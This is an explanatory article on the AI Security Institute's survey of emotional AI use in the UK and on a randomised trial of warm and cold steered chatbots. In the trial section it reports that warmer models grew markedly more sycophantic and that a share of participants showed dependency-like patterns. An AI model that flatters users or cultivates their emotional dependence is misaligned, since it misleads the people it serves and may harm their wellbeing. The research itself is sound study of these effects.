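# Use of AI for emotional support in the UK: the AI Security Institute's survey

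## What did the AI Security Institute ask, whom did it ask, and what did it find?

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Eight per cent did so weekly and another 4% daily. "Emotional use" is a convenient name for all three purposes, though it makes some of them sound more intimate than they are. For example, a person who chats idly to a smart speaker could fairly have answered yes.

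The AI Security Institute was set up in November 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the industry trade body techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The Institute mostly tests AI models. It has examined more than 30 leading ones to learn how well they can hack computers, help with laboratory biology or copy themselves, and how easily a determined user can get round their safeguards. On 18 December 2025 it published its first public summary of two years of this testing, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The survey takes up one page of a chapter on effects on society. The report gives recent cases of harm as the reason for looking into the subject, citing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and follows the survey with an analysis of Reddit posts written while a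 companion service was down.

A survey of people is an odd fit for a report on model testing, and the UK government and the Institute gave it different weight. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the report's contents as "controlled tests, not real-world use" and left the survey out of its headline findings, which were about cyber security, software, biology and chemistry. The Institute's blog post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, made emotional use one of the five. The limitations appendix in the web edition of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers only model testing. It omits how the Institute recruited its 2,028 respondents and how closely they resemble the wider population. Those details are in a research paper published the same month.

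### How often people turned to AI

The Institute's chart sorts all 2,028 respondents into six bands. The right-hand column below adds them up from the most frequent downwards.

| Use of AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction | Share of respondents | At least this often |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 4% | 4% |
| Every week | 8% | 12% |
| More than once a month | 6% | 18% |
| Once a month | 8% | 26% |
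| Less than once a month | 7% | 33% |
| Never | 67% | |

The Institute reports that 33% had used AI this way, "while 8% do so weekly, and 4% daily". The six frequency bands sum to 100%, so each person is counted in only one, and the 8% excludes the daily users. This means 12% used AI this way at least once a week, and 26% at least once a month.

The 33% who reported any emotional use had very different habits. About one in eight of them did it every day, and about one in five did it less than once a month. The figure also includes anyone who tried it only once. The daily users, the group most relevant to worries about dependence, number roughly 80 people.

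The executive summary gives the figure as "over a third of UK citizens", but in the data it is 33%. The difference is trivial, though it makes the finding sound more striking. "Citizens" is also imprecise, since the respondents were UK adults and the Institute published nothing about their nationality.

### Which products they used

The Institute also asked the people who reported emotional use what kind of AI they had used, with categories based on each product's purpose. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a chatbot built for many tasks. It can draft a letter or explain a tax form, and it will also discuss a break-up if the user brings one up. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is built for a relationship with an AI that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Voice assistants such as Alexa answer spoken requests, mostly through speakers and phones.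 The remaining named category covers chatbots built into other apps or video games.

General-purpose assistants accounted for 58%, voice assistants for 26%, chatbots in apps or games for 9%, companion apps for 5% and other products for 2%.

The Institute most likely calculated these percentages by dividing by the number of answers, although the caption describes them as proportions of the people who reported emotional use. The caption also says that respondents could pick more than one product. If many people had done so, shares of people would add up to more than 100%, but these add up to exactly 100%. The research paper behind the survey supports this explanation, because it reports 68% for general-purpose assistants where the Institute reports 58%.

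Both figures can be right if 68% is a share of users and 58% is a share of answers. A third of the sample is about 670 people, and 68% of them is about 455. If those 455 choices made up 58% of all answers, there were about 785 answers, or a little under 1.2 per person. That is plausible for a question where most people tick one box and a few tick two. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, and neither document confirms it.

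On either reading, fewer than 2% of the whole sample had used a product designed for companionship, because 5% of users would be 33 people and 5% of answers would be 39. Most of the emotional use the Institute counted took place on products that people probably had for other reasons.

### Where the 2,028 people came from

The Institute described its survey only as "census-representative". It said it had run several surveys and large randomised trials, but not which of them produced the 33%. The evidence suggests that the figure came from the entry questionnaire of a trial that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues carried out at the Institute and the University of Oxford, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Participants answered questions about their past use of AI, then talked to one for a few minutes every weekday for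 four weeks.

As far as anyone can tell, the people who answered the survey were the same people who joined the paper's four-week trial. The paper reports the same sample size and the same figures of 33%, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Kirk, Davidson and two of their co-authors are also listed as contributors to the Institute's report. The paper's introduction gives the size of the trial as 2,026, not 2,028, but the paper also says that the 1,996 people who had at least one session with the AI were 98.4% of the starting group, which fits a group of 2,028.

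Kirk and colleagues ran their studies between 4 April and 25 June 2025. The trial lasted four weeks, so participants must have filled in the entry questionnaire by about the end of May. Their answers describe the twelve months before that, and the figure was more than six months old when the Institute published it.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an opt-in panel of people who have volunteered to take online studies for pay. They set quotas to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and "census-representative" here refers only to those three traits. They also excluded people who failed attention checks.

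The paper describes the first question as being about prior use of AI for "companionship, emotional support or social interaction", with seven possible answers from "Every day" to "Never". The exact wording is in the supplementary materials. The Institute's chart has only six bands, so either two answers were merged or one that hardly anybody chose was left out. If the missing answer was something like "several times a week", the weekly band may include people whose use was closer to daily. A second question asked which kinds of product participants had used.

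Kirk and colleagues then looked at who was more likely to report emotional use, using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no answer from several traits at once. The traits included age, education, gender, disability, ethnicity, income, religion, mental and social health, and how often the person used AI for any purpose. Younger people were more likely to report emotional use, and heavy users of AI for any purpose were 11 times more likely to report it.

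The "11 times" figure comes from logistic regression and is a ratio of odds, not of percentages. Odds are the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. If 10% of light users said yes, their odds would be 1 to 9. Eleven times those odds is 11 to 9, or 55%. The gap is still very large, and it matters a good deal for how far the 33% can be trusted.

### How precise the figure is, and how biased

For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error due to chance is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.33 and *n* at 2,028, this is about 2 percentage points either way, giving an interval of 31% to 35%. The margin is 1.2 points for the weekly band (8%) and 0.9 points for the daily band (4%). The sample is large by the standards of opinion research, and the Institute's figure would be quite accurate if chance were the only source of error.

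The formula assumes, however, that every adult in the country had the same chance of being sampled. Their chances were far from equal here, because participants had to be online, to have joined a panel that pays for completing studies, and then to have entered a month-long study that consisted of talking to an AI. A larger sample recruited in the same way would reduce the margin of error but would not correct for these unequal chances.

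Quotas correct only for the traits they cover. They ensure that the sample has the right number of 70-year-olds, but a 70-year-old who does paid studies on a website is probably more at ease with new technology than most people that age. Quotas also don't correct for willingness to spend 21 sessions with a chatbot, and people who disliked AI or lacked the time had good reason not to take part.

Heavy users of AI are much more likely to report emotional use, so a sample with too many of them will overstate how common it is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10% of light users and 55% of heavy users have used AI for emotional support, which matches the elevenfold gap in odds worked out above. A sample split evenly between the two groups would produce an overall figure of 32.5%, close to the Institute's. If only a quarter of the population were heavy users, the true figure would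 be about 21%. Nobody knows the real proportions, so this example doesn't estimate the actual error, but it shows that a fairly ordinary recruitment bias could move the result by ten points, five times the margin of sampling error.

Other factors may have lowered the figure. People may be embarrassed to admit that they confide in a chatbot, even on an anonymous web form, and some who talk to Alexa for company may not think of it as AI. The pay may also have attracted people with no particular interest in the technology. On balance, though, 33% is more likely too high than too low as an estimate for all UK adults, and we can't tell from the survey by how much.

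The researchers' own data could partly test whether the month-long commitment attracted unusually keen AI users. For a companion study, Kirk and colleagues recruited another 1,506 people from the same panel, who had only one session with the AI and a follow-up survey about a month later. According to the paper, these people also answered questions about their past use before they began. If the longer commitment did attract keen users, emotional use should be lower in this group. The Institute's report gives the figure for the larger group only. Even if the two groups matched exactly, both would still share the bias of the panel itself.

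### What the figure cannot support

The Institute introduced the survey by saying that people are "increasingly turning to AI systems" for emotional support or social interaction, and its blog post said AI companionship was "on the rise". Both claims may well be true, but a single survey cannot establish them, because measuring a trend requires at least two surveys at different dates, with the same wording and the same kind of sample. Respondents were asked to think back over the "past year", but their answers give only one figure for the whole period. The Institute intends to publish its report regularly, so it could repeat the question and use the 33% as a baseline.

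News coverage went further from the data. On the day of publication, the technology site eWeek described all three purposes as therapy in its headline, *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025). The researchers did not ask about therapy. Respondents could answer yes if they had used AI only for social interaction, and voice assistants made up about a quarter of the product answers. The article also said that general-purpose assistants accounted for nearly six in ten "emotional AI interactions", but the survey did not count interactions. A person who had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT and a person who had one were each counted once, so the product shares cannot show which products account for most conversations.

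*A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*, a report on the web portal GMX, kept only one of the three purposes. It also said that a majority of the 2,000 people polled were turning to AI for social and emotional interactions, when 67% had never done so. Perhaps the writer read the 58% figure for general-purpose assistants, which is a share of users, as a share of everyone polled. The same mistake would explain why the article says 5% of people use bots designed as friends or romantic partners, about three times the share of the sample that the Institute's data imply.

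The survey question listed three purposes joined by "or", and the Institute published no breakdown between them. The 33% therefore cannot be divided into people who sought comfort, people who wanted company and people who were just chatting, and any of the three could be the largest group. The Institute's text and chart labels shorten the question to use "for emotional purposes", and the summary leaves out companionship.

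## How does one in three compare with other counts, and why do they differ?

In other surveys, the share of adults who turn to AI for something personal ranges from about 6% to 43%. Most of that spread comes from differences in whom the researchers counted, what they asked, what period they asked about, and where they recruited respondents. After rough adjustment for these differences, the Institute's 33% looks high for UK adults as a whole. About one in five is a better guess for its broad question, and about one in ten for emotional support alone.

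### The main surveys

The closest match comes from *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study supported by the AI Security Institute. The study surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Of those who used AI chatbots at least once a week, 31% used them for personal and emotional support. Of the whole sample, 20.2% had ever used a companion app.

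*Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reported that 54% of adults used AI tools and that 12% of those users did so for conversation. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November, covered both children and adults. Among adults, 12% had talked to AI characters and 8% had used chatbots for mental health, according to the news site bdnews24 (2026). The children's results appear in Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). The highest UK figure comes from a survey by the price-comparison service Uswitch, covered in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026).

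The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of US adults who use the internet had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Two smaller US polls, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) and YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), used narrower questions.

| Survey and date | Country and sample | Percentage of whom | What people reported | Result |
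|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, April–May 2025 | UK, 2,028 adults | All respondents | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts, December 2025 | UK, 2,002 adults | Weekly chatbot users | Personal and emotional support, at least occasionally | 31% |
| Enock and Margetts, December 2025 | UK, 2,002 adults | All respondents | Ever used a companion app | 20.2% |
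| Ofcom, September–November 2025 | UK, 7,533 people aged 16+ | AI users | Conversation | 12% |
| bdnews24 on Ofcom, published November 2026 | Great Britain, 2,081 adults | Adults or chatbot users (unclear) | Mental health purposes | 8% |
| Advanced Television on Uswitch, published August 2026 | UK adults | All respondents | Ever asked for advice on something personal | 43% |
| Children of the Digital Age on Ofcom, August–September 2026 | UK, 2,004 children aged 8–17 | Chatbot users | Company or someone to talk to | 9% |
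| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | US, 4,268 adults | Internet users | Social, emotional or personal purposes | 27% |
| Verasight, May 2026 | US, 1,000 adults | All respondents | Ever used a companion app | 35% |
| YouGov, April 2026 | US, 1,082 adults | Respondents shown this item | Advice on a personal matter | 25% |

### One in three of whom?

The Oxford 31% and the Institute's 33% are percentages of different groups. The Oxford figure covers only people who used a chatbot at least weekly. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 92.7% had used a chatbot, and 73.4% of those used one at least weekly, so weekly users were 68% of the sample. Since 31% of 68% is 21%, at least 21% of the whole sample had sought support from a chatbot. The total could be higher because this calculation leaves out people who sought support but used a chatbot less than weekly.

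The same conversion lowers Ofcom's figures. Twelve per cent of the 54% who use AI tools is about 6% of UK adults. Of online children, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Nine per cent of those users, or about 7% of online children, did so for company or someone to talk to. In its report on the November 2026 adult figures, bdnews24 said that 64% had recently used a chatbot but did not make clear whether the 12% and 8% are shares of adults or of users. If they are shares of users, they equal about 8% and 5% of adults.

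Headlines often leave out the base. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* cites a November 2025 announcement by the charity Mental Health UK that "over one in three" were using chatbots for mental health support, but the headline leaves out which group this is a share of. Even if it meant chatbot users, a third of the 54% of adults who used AI tools that autumn would be 18% of adults, more than twice the 8% in Ofcom's later survey, so a difference of base doesn't fully explain the gap.

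### What counts, and over how long

The Institute asked about three purposes at once and counted anyone who reported at least one, whereas Enock and Margetts asked about each purpose separately. Among their weekly users, 31% sought personal and emotional support at least occasionally, 24.9% held "deep and meaningful conversations" and 14% engaged in role-play. These add up to 70%, but many people will have reported more than one. The share with at least one must therefore lie between 31% and 70% of weekly users, or between 21% and 48% of the whole sample. The Institute's 33% falls within the whole-sample range. The anonymised Oxford data are public, so anyone could work out the exact overlap.

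The Oxford researchers told respondents to leave out voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which made up about a quarter of the product answers in the Institute's survey. That would tend to lower the Oxford figure, but another detail of the wording would tend to raise it. The examples of personal and emotional support included asking for help with important decisions, so someone choosing between two job offers could answer yes without seeking comfort.

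The wording of the question also affects who appears to use AI for emotional purposes. Among weekly users in the Oxford survey, men had 32% lower odds than other respondents of seeking personal support, but 51% higher odds of role-playing. A survey that asked only about support would therefore make emotional use look more female than one that asked only about role-play.

Surveys that ask about "advice" get the largest numbers because the word covers so much. In Uswitch's survey, the 43% had mostly asked about their health, money or career. YouGov listed health advice separately, at 30%, and found 25% for advice on "a personal matter". Ofcom's word, "conversation", is also vague. Ofcom presented its 12% under the heading of companionship, and Carrigan (2026), in *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools*, reasonably objected to treating the two as the same. Arguing with a chatbot about football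 is a conversation, but someone who asks it how to get through a break-up may think of that as looking for information. In a separate project, Ofcom has interviewed about 20 people repeatedly over the years. Some wanted break-up advice or company while working from home, but the sample is too small to show how common that is.

The American figure of 27% is similarly broad, covering purposes from amusement to romantic chat (Rainie, 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions*). Half of these "AI companion users", or about 13% or 14% of American adults online, agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. That figure is more useful to compare with emotional support in Britain, though it comes from a different kind of question.

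The period a question covers affects the result, but less than the wording does. The Institute asked about the past year, so its 33% includes people who used AI for emotional support less than once a month. Without them, the figure is 26%. Ofcom's April report describes what AI users do now, without stating a period, so a respondent who tried it last winter might well leave that out.

The spread of AI between surveys also can't explain why the AI Security Institute's figure is higher than most. Enock and Margetts cite a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 40% of the UK public had used a language model, and a 2026 survey by Ipsos for the BBC in which 58% had. If this growth were the main cause of the differences, later surveys should have found more emotional use than the AI Security Institute did in spring 2025.

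### The effect of recruiting from an online panel

The Oxford survey is especially useful for judging the Institute's because both recruited from Prolific, an opt-in panel. In the Oxford sample, 68% used a chatbot at least weekly, compared with 35% in the BBC survey. The Oxford survey also found that 92.7% had ever used a chatbot, while Ofcom, which combined online panels with face-to-face interviews, found that 54% of adults used AI tools. The questions differ a little, but not enough to explain gaps this large.

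Enock and Margetts say their rates of use are unlikely to represent the UK, and they recommend their survey as evidence of how users behave. Their respondents matched the population on age, gender and region, but 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good and 59% had a degree. The surplus of frequent users matters a lot here, but the surplus of graduates probably doesn't, because education did not predict personal and emotional use among weekly users.

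The BBC figure allows a crude correction. If 35% of UK adults use a chatbot weekly and 31% of those users seek personal and emotional support from it, then about 11% of all adults do both. This assumes that weekly users on the panel behave like weekly users elsewhere, and it again leaves out less frequent users.

A similar correction can be tried on the Institute's 33%, using the finding by Kirk and colleagues that heavy AI users had 11 times the odds of reporting emotional use. Suppose that "heavy" means weekly and that 68% of the Institute's respondents were weekly users, as in the Oxford sample. An overall figure of 33% then requires emotional use by about 45% of weekly users and 7% of everyone else. With weekly users at 35% of the population instead of 68%, the total is

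0.35 × 45% + 0.65 × 7% ≈ 20%.

This is a rough estimate. Kirk and colleagues may have used a different threshold for heavy use, the elevenfold figure is already adjusted for other traits, and the Oxford survey took place more than half a year later, when more people used chatbots. But the estimate is based on measured rates of AI use, and it suggests that recruitment alone could have raised the Institute's figure by more than ten percentage points.

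A better survey would start from a random sample of addresses and include people who are not online. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) went some way towards this by interviewing some panel members by telephone and, in earlier years, giving tablets and data plans to people without home internet. A similar British survey that included the Institute's question would settle most of the uncertainty about the 33%.

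### Have 2% or 20% of adults used a companion app?

The two Prolific surveys disagree most about companion apps. The Institute's figures imply that about 1.7% of its sample used them (5% of the 33%). The Oxford figure, 20.2%, is about twelve times as large.

Recruitment is a poor explanation for the difference, since both surveys used the same panel. If anything, the Institute's month-long trial should have drawn keener users. The Institute's figure covers the past year and the Oxford figure covers a whole lifetime, but that doesn't explain the full gap either. Of the Oxford respondents who had used a companion app, 44% said they did so at least weekly. That is about 9% of the whole sample, still five times the Institute's figure for any use in a year. Growth in the seven or eight months between the surveys could explain some of the difference, but hardly a fivefold increase.

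The remaining explanations are the wording and order of the questions. The Institute put its product question only to people who had already reported emotional use. Someone who acts out detective stories on Character.AI and thinks of this as a game would have answered no to emotional use, and so would not have been counted. Enock and Margetts put their question to everyone who had ever used a chatbot. Role-play was common enough in their sample to explain a good part of the gap, as the 14% of weekly users who did it make up nearly 10% of all respondents.

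Some people probably also misunderstood the Oxford question. It described a companion as a chatbot designed for "emotional support, friendship and conversation" and gave Character.AI and Replika as examples. A respondent who has long chats with ChatGPT could easily have said yes. The Institute's respondents could choose a general-purpose assistant from the same list, which made this mistake less likely.

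American data have the same oddity, with a higher figure for the narrower activity. In May 2026 Verasight found that 35% of adults had used "AI companion apps", but only 27% of internet users reported social, emotional or personal use of any kind of AI that month. Many people who say yes to a direct question about companion apps seem to have used only an ordinary assistant. Surveys could check this by asking them to name the app. Until one does, the Institute's 2% is probably the better guide to the use of companion apps for emotional support, but too low as a count of everyone who has tried one.

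### Young people

Age was the most consistent predictor in the Oxford survey. Among weekly users, the odds of personal and emotional use were 26% lower for each additional ten years of age, or about 70% lower for someone forty years older. A survey of young adults should therefore find much more emotional use than a survey of all ages.

Estimates for young people are no more consistent than those for adults. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reported that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK had interacted with an AI companion, and that two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. The first figure is hard to accept literally, because in Ofcom's survey that autumn, 79% of people aged 16 to 24 used AI tools of any kind, including for homework and office work. Either almost every young user of AI has also tried a companion, or Autonomy's respondents understood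 the word to include ordinary assistants.

Surveys of children give lower figures when they ask about companionship. Ofcom found that 9% of child users wanted company or someone to talk to, and Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) reported that 12% of children who use chatbots talk to them because they have no one else to speak with. These figures are fairly close, given the different wording. But in the same Internet Matters research, 23% had sought advice and 35% said that chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, so the choice of question can triple the result within one group of children.

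American adults show the same pattern. Of the AI companion users in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, but 67% had used it for advice on health, fitness or lifestyle.

### Why company records show much smaller shares

AI companies can look at conversations directly, and they find far less emotional use than surveys do. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people sought emotional support, personal advice or companionship in 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude. That figure is compatible with the survey's one in three because Anthropic counted conversations, while the Institute counted people.

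In a hypothetical group of 300 users, each person has 100 conversations with a chatbot a year, mostly about work, cooking and travel. A hundred of them also talk to it about their feelings, in nine conversations a year each on average. A third of the users have then used it for emotional support, but those conversations make up only 900 of the 30,000, or 3%.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly people use AI for emotional support. Suppose each daily user in the Institute's survey had one emotional conversation a day, each weekly user had one a week, and so on for less frequent users. The daily users, 4% of the sample, would then account for about two thirds of all emotional conversations. A company's records therefore come mostly from these few people, although most of the 33% use AI this way only now and then.

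But counting different things may not explain the whole gap. On the same assumptions, the Institute's respondents, including those who never use AI, would have averaged about 21 emotional conversations a year. If these were only 3% of all their conversations, respondents would have averaged about 700 conversations a year, or two a day, which seems too many for spring 2025.

The counts may differ partly because people overstate how often they do things when a survey offers them neat categories. Claude's users are also not a cross-section of British adults, and many use it for programming and other work. Anthropic's records do not cover Alexa or Replika. A long conversation about a spreadsheet that turns to the user's bad marriage for five minutes might also be recorded as work, though the user would remember it as support.

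## Does emotional use make people dependent on AI?

Emotional use of AI probably makes some people want more of it without enjoying it more, but researchers have so far measured only small effects. The Institute's survey cannot show whether people become dependent, because it asked how often they turned to AI, not how they would cope without it. Some of the 4% who did so every day may be like someone who phones a sister every evening, while others may be unable to get through the evening without it.

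Emotional dependence means continuing to want an AI's company, or wanting it more, without a matching level of enjoyment or benefit. This standard is looser than the one for severe addiction, in which people carry on despite damage to their health or livelihood. Using an AI every day is not enough to meet either standard. The Institute's evidence on dependence comes from posts on an online forum and from the randomised trial whose entry questionnaire produced the 33% figure.

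### The Character.AI outage

The AI Security Institute studied a Reddit forum where about 2.5 million members discuss the companion app Character.AI. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June, that rose to roughly 1,000, and negative posts surged. Many posters described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some said they were losing sleep or neglecting responsibilities. Others asked fellow users for support.

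The posts are good evidence that some people feel the loss of a companion app keenly, but they do not show how many. The Institute said it had studied the activity of more than two million users, but that figure is the forum's membership, not the number of people who posted. Even if the peak rate had lasted a full day, with a different author for every post, fewer than 1% of members would have posted. People who were upset also had more reason to post than people who were not. The Institute did not publish a count of the posts that described withdrawal. It wrote of "large numbers" of them in its report but only "some" in a web summary.

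Any popular service, including a banking app, draws complaints when it fails. The Institute published no comparison between the Character.AI outage and one at a video game or streaming service of similar size. If Character.AI users reported anxiety and lost sleep far more often than users of those services, companionship would be a likely reason. The outage is also weak evidence about most of the emotional use in the Institute's survey, since fewer than 2% of respondents had used a companion app for these purposes.

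### How the trial worked

The trial provides better evidence because Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and friend-like. They also randomised whether the person would discuss personal matters or UK politics, and whether the model would receive summaries of earlier conversations as a form of memory.

The weekday conversations lasted 5 to 10 minutes each over the four weeks. Participants in the emotional group chose from 25 topics covering health, careers and relationships. Those in the political group chose from 25 current issues, and the AI always argued in favour of the proposal on the chosen issue. Of the 2,028 people who entered, 1,820 reached the final session. Dropout rates did not differ detectably between the groups, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

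Of the 1,506 people in the separate single-session study, 1,303 answered the follow-up survey, with no further sessions in between.

The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which its developer, Meta, lets anyone download and modify. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's manner by adding another list, known as a steering vector, at layer 31:

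new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector.

The researchers trained the vector on pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one distant. They adjusted it until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant reply more likely. The multiplier λ controls how strongly the vector is added or subtracted, and the trial used values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At the positive values it is more likely to joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user, which the researchers call "relationship-seeking" behaviour. Most of their results compare the two positive values with the two negative ones and leave out 0.

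The researchers steered the models instead of instructing them to be friendly because users can persuade a model to ignore such instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a less friendly manner, instructed models fell by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models changed by less than a quarter of a point.

The setting that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, or more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, the most extreme settings tested. The trial used a narrower range, but some of the attachment to the warmer versions may still have been a response to flattery.

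### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes while barely enjoying them. To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked participants after every conversation to rate how likeable and engaging the AI was, on scales from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which participants reported every Friday by rating their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

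After the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Slightly less than half of the change came from falling ratings of the warm versions, which dropped by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. The rest came from ratings of the cold versions, which rose by 0.19 points per session. People got used to the cold AI at least as much as they tired of the warm one. They rated the two about equally helpful throughout.

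Wanting showed a different pattern. Separation distress, averaged over the four weeks, was 6.04 points higher on a 100-point scale with a warm AI. At the end of the trial, people who had talked to a warm AI also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, adjusting for their answers at the start. Emotional topics raised that rating by 7.5 points compared with political ones. These are moderate shifts in the average answer and do not mean that an extra 6% of people became attached.

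Warm versions also made people feel about 10 points more understood and shifted their view of the AI about 14 points from tool towards friend, although the average participant still saw it as closer to a tool. Memory made little difference to most results, perhaps partly because people thought the warm versions remembered more of their past conversations, even when those versions had no memory of them.

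Attachment and the desire for future companionship both peaked at moderate warmth, a λ of 0.5, and were lower at 1, perhaps because a machine that gushes or claims to have had a childhood puts people off. This matters for general-purpose assistants, most of which are only moderately warm. Kirk and colleagues had another AI model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.27, roughly halfway between unmodified Llama and the setting that produced the most attachment.

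The evidence that wanting grew over time is weaker than the evidence that warmth increased it. Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer versions, but most of the rise came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, participants knew that the conversations would resume on Monday, whereas on the fourth the same question was about losing them permanently. The researchers reasonably interpret the jump as a reaction to losing access, but it is poor evidence of a craving that builds from week to week.

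Some participants may have been sad to finish the study itself, which 93% said they had enjoyed. That could explain part of the rise but not the gap between warm and cold versions, since both groups followed the same routine.

Kirk and colleagues also used a measure that did not rely on people describing their own feelings. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and leaving at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Forty-four per cent chose to say goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in the single-session study, which implies a rate of about 28% there.

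The results on goodbyes only partly support the other results. Averaged across settings, people did not say goodbye detectably more often to warm versions than to cold ones, partly because they said it surprisingly often to the coldest version. The difference between one session and a month is also hard to interpret because participants were not randomly assigned to the studies, and people willing to commit to a month of conversations may be more likely to say goodbye anyway.

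### Did nearly a quarter of participants become dependent?

The researchers then looked at each person's trends over the month and sorted participants into four groups.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less nominally fit the definition of emotional dependence, and Kirk and colleagues describe the pattern as "signals of dependency formation". This doesn't show that 23% of participants became dependent, because the groups are based only on the direction of each trend, not its size. A person whose distress rose from 10 to 12 while liking fell from 80 to 79 would count the same as a person who was miserable without the AI. The trend in wanting is also based on only four weekly answers, including the unusual last one.

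Some people would fall into this group by chance. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of participants (68% of 41%) would show both. The actual share was lower, so wanting and liking tended to move together, as they do for most things people enjoy.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative, because imprecise measurement should affect them all about equally. Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional case of the dependency pattern for every 23 people who talked to a warm AI instead of a cold one. That is an increase of 4.3 percentage points, and the odds ratio they report implies a rise from about 21% to about 25%. For warm AI and emotional topics combined, they estimate one additional case per 11 people, or 9.1 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 27%.

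The combined result is more relevant to emotional use and has stronger statistical support. The result for warmth alone is borderline. Its *p*-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.05. In both comparisons, most of the people with the dependency pattern would have shown it anyway.

### Emotional and social health

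People's growing desire for an AI's company would be less worrying if that company were good for them. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social ties before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). An average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation is therefore unlikely, though a few people could have benefited or been harmed substantially without changing the average much. Warm versions left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

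The topic of conversation made a small difference. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, a difference of −0.06 standard deviations (interval −0.11 to −0.01). If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who had discussed politics would have the better score about 52 times in 100.

This gap could mean that emotional conversations harmed people or that political ones helped them. To find out, the researchers compared each group with people who had only one session. The political group ended up 0.09 standard deviations better off than its single-session counterpart, and the emotional group 0.01 better off. Kirk and colleagues concluded that people who had emotional conversations may have missed a benefit of talking about something else.

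The latest version of the paper gives the interval around the 0.09 as 0.08 to 0.25. This appears to be an error, because an interval of this kind should centre on its estimate, and the midpoint here is about 0.17. The mistake is probably in the interval, not the estimate. An improvement of 0.09 for political topics is 0.08 more than the 0.01 for emotional ones, which is close to the 0.06 from the randomised comparison, whereas an improvement of 0.17 would make the difference 0.16. If the interval were as wide as the one for emotional topics, it would run from roughly 0.03 to 0.15.

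Even with a corrected interval, the opportunity-cost explanation would be tentative, because people were not randomly assigned to one session or a month of them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this but note that both groups came from the same panel and that they adjusted for health at the start. That helps, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ in other ways. The emotional group was also given health information to read each week, while the political group was given news coverage. And people who have spent a month discussing their problems may be thinking about them when they fill in a questionnaire about how they feel.

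### Paid conversations and ordinary use

Paying participants limits what the trial can show about ordinary life, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between warm and cold versions, since payment was the same for both. Someone who tires of a chatbot at home can stop using it, which may happen before much attachment forms, whereas participants had a financial reason to continue. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that paid volunteers may not behave like real users. Participants also discussed with the AI each week whether they wanted to stay in the study, an unusual topic for an assistant.

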